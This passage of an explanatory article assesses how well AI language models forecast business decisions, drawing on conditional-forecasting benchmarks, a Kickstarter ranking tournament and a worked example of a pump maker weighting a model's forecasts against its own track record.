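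FutureSearch uses a simpler method. It tells its forecasting system to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome under each option, including how other people would react. FutureSearch recommends this only when a particular person is deciding and supplies the background, and the decision is close and hard to reverse. If a committee decides, the system may reason about what could have led the committee to its choice, which brings back the original problem. A grant decision usually meets all four conditions. A price cut can meet the first three, but the firm could reverse it next month.

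FutureSearch says its system seems to do as well as a very good human adviser. It bases this on reading the system's reasoning, not on scored forecasts of the effects of decisions, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. It also admits that it has not fixed the problem in the example of the law.

### Replaying a simulated world

History happens only once, so researchers can't see what would have followed from a decision nobody made. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, the systems did markedly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, partly, it seemed, because they didn't fully understand the conditional questions. The researchers Alexander interviewed in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. The institute is preparing a new benchmark, with results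 due in a few months.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasts on simulated worlds, including Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization* in which several nations build cities, trade and fight. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play on from the same point. In a pilot, the researchers switched one nation's government to a republic and asked Claude Opus 4.5 about the altered game. The model's Brier score rose from 0.169 to 0.360, which is worse than answering 0.5 to every question. With conditional wording but no real change, the score was 0.165, so the wording alone didn't cause the error. The paper describes these tests as demonstrations because they were too small to measure the effect reliably.

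In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a larger paper under the same title, *ForecastBench-Sim*, which tested 24 models. The researchers ran eight Freeciv games to turn 60 and then replayed each from that point 1,000 times. The share of replays in which an event happened gave its probability. Measuring each forecast against that probability, instead of against a single outcome, takes chance out of the score. However, the models saw only a written report of the game, so their remaining error comes from missing information as well as poor reasoning.

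Each of the 24 models forecast an event, learned one true fact about the turns that followed, and forecast again. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than 0.05, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move, and on average their second forecasts were no better than their first. The mean squared distance from the true probability was 0.119. A rule that ignored the fact and forecast from how often such events happened in the other games scored 0.064, and none of the models beat it.

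However, most of the 0.119 probably came from forecasting the game badly rather than from mishandling the condition, since someone who knew the event's ordinary probability and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015. The simple rule also used results from other games that the models were not given, and the researchers used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could choose one. A specialised system with search and more time to reason might do considerably better.

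The models did better on a causal question. The same researchers simulated an epidemic among 5,000 people and told the models that a quarter, half or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a simple rule that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally had smaller errors. The equations for how vaccination slows an epidemic are in textbooks, but no comparable equations exist for how a rival will respond to a price cut.

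Models' long-range forecasts were too low in some tests and too high in others. When models forecast quantities in Freeciv 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded their 75th percentile 56% of the time instead of the expected 25%. On historical US measles data, 20 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded it 82% of the time. But *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) reported that more capable models set the top of their range too high when something grows fast and then stops. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high.

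The two papers share authors and use the same measles records, but their findings about the top of the range are hard to reconcile. Together they give a company good reason to compare a model's long-range estimates with a simple rule, such as extending the past trend or assuming no change, before planning a factory around those estimates.

### Models and managers rank new ventures

The best direct evidence that models can help with strategy comes from the tournament in which Csaszar and colleagues asked models and people to rank 30 technology projects on Kickstarter. The forecasters ranked the projects between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while all 30 were still raising money, and the researchers published the rankings before anyone knew the results.

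Every forecaster read the same summaries of about 500 words, which described each project's product, team and risks but left out its name and how much it had raised so far. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, and projects that won more comparisons ranked higher. The 346 managers split the same 870 comparisons among themselves, taking a few each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without computer help.

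| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by its top five, as a share of the true top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| All managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the forecaster ranked all the projects correctly, and 0 means the ranking was unrelated to the results. Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, because chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Gemini was also the best of about 20 models, so its score of 0.74 probably includes some luck, although several versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71.

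The managers do better in the last column. The projects raised between $10 and about $482,000, so an investor who can back only five needs to find the few very large successes. The managers ordered the mediocre projects almost at random, but their combined top five raised 85% as much as the true top five. The best investor ranked the whole list better but missed some of the largest projects. A company that wants to know whether a model would improve its choices should score the choices the model would have made, as well as the accuracy of its whole ranking.

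Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, this time with only models. The correlations were somewhat lower, but mostly the same models did well, so the first result probably did not depend on a lucky set of projects.

The test covers one part of strategy, choosing between proposals that other people have already written. Csaszar and colleagues note that it left out rivals' reactions, long horizons, and outcomes that depend on the firm making the forecast, as when a company buys another and has to combine the two. The results are a good reason to let a model do a first sift of hundreds of proposals, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if the firm launched one of them at a lower price.

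### Beliefs that the data do not yet support

Some strategy scholars think forecasting from data is the wrong place to start. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that AI is largely backward-looking because it learns statistical patterns from what people have already written. They argue that a person can hold a belief the evidence doesn't yet support, work out what would have to be true for it to prove right, and run experiments that produce new evidence. They call this mismatch between a belief and the existing evidence a data-belief asymmetry.

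Around 1900, the public record on heavier-than-air flight consisted mostly of failed machines, and several prominent scientists doubted that people would ever fly in a practical way. The Wright brothers had their own ideas about what the failed machines lacked, tested wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, and flew in 1903. A forecaster who relied on the record would presumably have advised them against trying. This example matters for business because a strategy that public data clearly support is open to every competitor who reads the same data.

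Felin and Holweg's argument has drawn several replies. *A Review of "Theory Is All You Need" by Felin and Holweg* argues that a well-prompted model can also start from an unsupported belief and so begin to create knowledge. Csaszar and colleagues say that a system that only repeated patterns from its training data would hardly have outdone managers on ventures that didn't exist when it was trained. But they accept that ranking Kickstarter projects may not require the theory-building that Felin and Holweg have in mind. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), which introduces a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, grants that AI has significant limitations in causal reasoning, but says that AI is changing quickly and already rivals experienced professionals at producing plausible strategic options.

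One experiment partly supports Felin and Holweg. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on 40 real policies whose effects researchers had already measured. The models could use causal knowledge, but they failed when the true effect was counterintuitive. They are likely to have the same difficulty with a contrarian strategy.

Felin and Holweg's argument is strongest where a company has to try a strategy to find out whether it works. Hayek similarly saw competition as a way to discover things that nobody knows beforehand.

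Forecasts can still be useful for unusual strategies. In 1900 a careful forecaster could reasonably have given any one inventor a 2% chance of flying within five years, since nearly all of them failed. The Wright brothers could accept that figure and still be right to try. If an attempt costs $1 million and success is worth $100 million, a 2% chance is worth $2 million on average. A board that rejects every proposal that a model gives a low probability would wrongly reject this one, even if the forecast were right, because the decision also depends on the cost and the payoff.

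People who believe in an unusual plan tend to overrate it, as Google's project teams did when they bet on their own deadlines. The model's estimate of how similar attempts have gone is a useful check on their optimism. If the plan still looks promising after that check, the next step is usually a cheap experiment.

### Sorting an organisation's questions

An organisation can decide how much to rely on a model by sorting its questions before it asks for any forecasts. Four checks do most of the work:

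- Who would learn the answer first? If it is a few people who have no reason to publish it, a model reading public sources starts at a disadvantage.
- Are comparable past cases public? If so, a model can find out how often such things happen.
- Does the outcome rest on one person's undisclosed decision? The more it does, the more an insider can know that a model can't.
- Does a deep market exist? If many informed people trade on the question, the price is the forecast to beat.

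The pump maker has four questions for 2027. The last column shows where it should begin.

| Question | Who learns first? | Public past cases? | One person's undisclosed decision? | Deep market? | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will copper cost more on 30 June than today? | Everyone at once | Decades of prices | No | Yes | The market |
| Will the regulator approve the new pump by 30 September? | The regulator's staff | Yes, if the regulator publishes its decisions | Partly | No | The model, with the firm's own file |
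| Will the castings arrive by 15 March? | The foundry's manager | No | Often | No | The buyer |
| Will an 8% price cut raise profit? | Nobody, until after the cut | Few, and hard to compare | Yes, the rival's | No | A trial |

Mining companies, manufacturers and banks all trade copper, so its price already reflects much of what they know. Option prices show roughly how likely traders think a large rise is, because an option to buy copper at a set price is worth more when they expect the metal to rise above that price. A language model would have to forecast better than these markets, and the models Murphy tested predicted share prices about as well as a coin toss. The firm may not need a forecast at all, because it can agree a price now for copper it will receive in June.

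A model can do much of the work of forecasting whether a regulator will approve a firm's new pump on time. Suppose the regulator's public register shows that it approved 60 of 80 similar pumps on time, which suggests a probability of 0.75 for this one. But the firm has received a letter asking for a second round of tests, and the register doesn't list such letters. A consultant who has handled many applications estimates that three-quarters of the late ones received a letter like this, compared with a fifth of those approved on time. The probability of approval on time then falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.1875), or about 0.44. The firm can give the model both the letter and the consultant's estimate. The regulator's staff still know more, but they have to follow published rules, which limits how far one person's decision can surprise an outsider.

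For castings, information about the furnace and the order book is private, so the firm should start from the buyer's probability estimate. A model with access to the firm's delivery records may still add useful information.

The price-cut question fails every check, but the directors can break it into parts. Suppose each pump sells for $1,000 and costs $700 to make. An 8% price cut reduces the profit on each pump from $300 to $220, so the firm must sell about 36% more pumps to earn as much as before.

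| | Pumps sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 1,000 | $300,000 |
| Cut, and the rival keeps its price | 1,500 | $330,000 |
| Cut, and the rival matches it | 1,050 | $231,000 |

On these figures, the price cut increases profit on average only if the chance that the rival will match it is below about 30%. The answer to the directors' question about profit therefore depends on the rival's decision. A language model can look up how the rival reacted to earlier price cuts and what its managers have told investors about defending market share. The pump maker's salespeople may have heard more from customers who buy from both companies. Nobody can observe the rival's decision in advance, and the rival may not have considered it yet.

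The sales figures in the table are forecasts too, and the firm's history is a poor guide to them. If it has usually cut prices when orders were falling, its records will show low sales after price cuts, for the same reason that the model associated the law with disaster. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* advises users to ask a causal question whenever the condition is something they control. A model that read the pump maker's sales history without knowing why the firm had cut prices could easily predict the sales that usually follow a price cut instead of the effect of cutting prices now.

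A trial gives better evidence. The firm could randomly choose 10 of its 20 sales regions, cut the price there for three months and compare the two groups. Because the choice is random, falling demand can't explain a systematic difference between them. However, customers in the other regions might order from a region where the pump is cheaper, and the rival might ignore a regional cut but match a national one. Even so, the directors would know how customers respond and would mainly need to forecast the rival's response.

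A firm should reconsider whether a forecasting question needs private knowledge whenever an important fact becomes available. For example, once a foundry confirms in writing that it has shipped the castings, the buyer no longer knows more about the shipment than a model that can read the firm's email.

### Setting the model's weight from a record

A firm can sort its questions to choose which forecast to start from, then use a scored record to decide how far to move that forecast towards the model's. Before the answer to each question is known, the firm records its existing forecast g and, separately, the model's forecast f. It adds the outcome y later. With d = f − g and e = g − y, the best weight for the model is −E[de]/E[d²], the same formula as for a market price.

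Take 200 orders to which the buyer gave a 0.3 chance of arriving late. The model split them into two equal groups.

| Model's forecast | Orders | Arrived late | d | Average e | Blend with a weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 36 | +0.2 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 24 | −0.2 | +0.06 | 0.24 |

The model always differed from the buyer by 0.2, so E[d²] is 0.04. In both groups the average of d times e is −0.012. The best weight on the model is therefore 0.012 / 0.04 = 0.3, and blending improves the Brier score by 0.012² / 0.04 = 0.0036, from the buyer's 0.2100 to 0.2064. The model alone would have scored 0.226, worse than the buyer. Its forecasts correctly showed which orders were riskier but exaggerated the difference. The blend matches the rates at which the orders were late.

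With 200 orders, this weight has a standard error of about 0.16, so the best weight for future orders could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.6. The improvement of 0.0036 is also calculated on the orders used to choose the weight, so it will usually be smaller on new ones.

Tiwari and colleagues left the existing forecast unchanged until 150 questions had resolved, and they pulled the weights for each type of question towards the weights for the whole record. The estimate from a type with n resolved questions counts for n/(n + 50) of that type's final weight, and the rest comes from the whole record. If the model's weight is 0.2 over the whole record but 0.9 on five questions about rivals' prices, those five count for 5/55, or about 9%, and the firm would use a weight of about 0.26. These safeguards keep a few lucky forecasts from giving the model control over an important decision.

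A company can quickly build part of a track record for AI forecasts on private questions, such as whether a pump maker will deliver on time, because a model's training data is unlikely to contain the delivery dates. It can ask a new model about last year's orders, as long as it supplies only documents from before each forecast date. The company's buyer remembers which orders were late, so comparing her with the model requires forecasts she wrote down at the time. Without them, the company can still compare the model with the usual rate of late deliveries. When the AI vendor replaces the model with a new version, the company can rerun the old questions before giving the new version's forecasts the same weight.

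At 200 orders a year, the pump maker would reach 150 resolved delivery questions in about nine months, but it will never have 150 price cuts to score. For strategic decisions, it has to score forecasts on the smaller questions those decisions depend on, such as whether a rival changes its list price within 60 days or whether sales in the trial regions rise by 36%. These resolve within months, and the firm can ask similar ones whenever it or a competitor changes a price.
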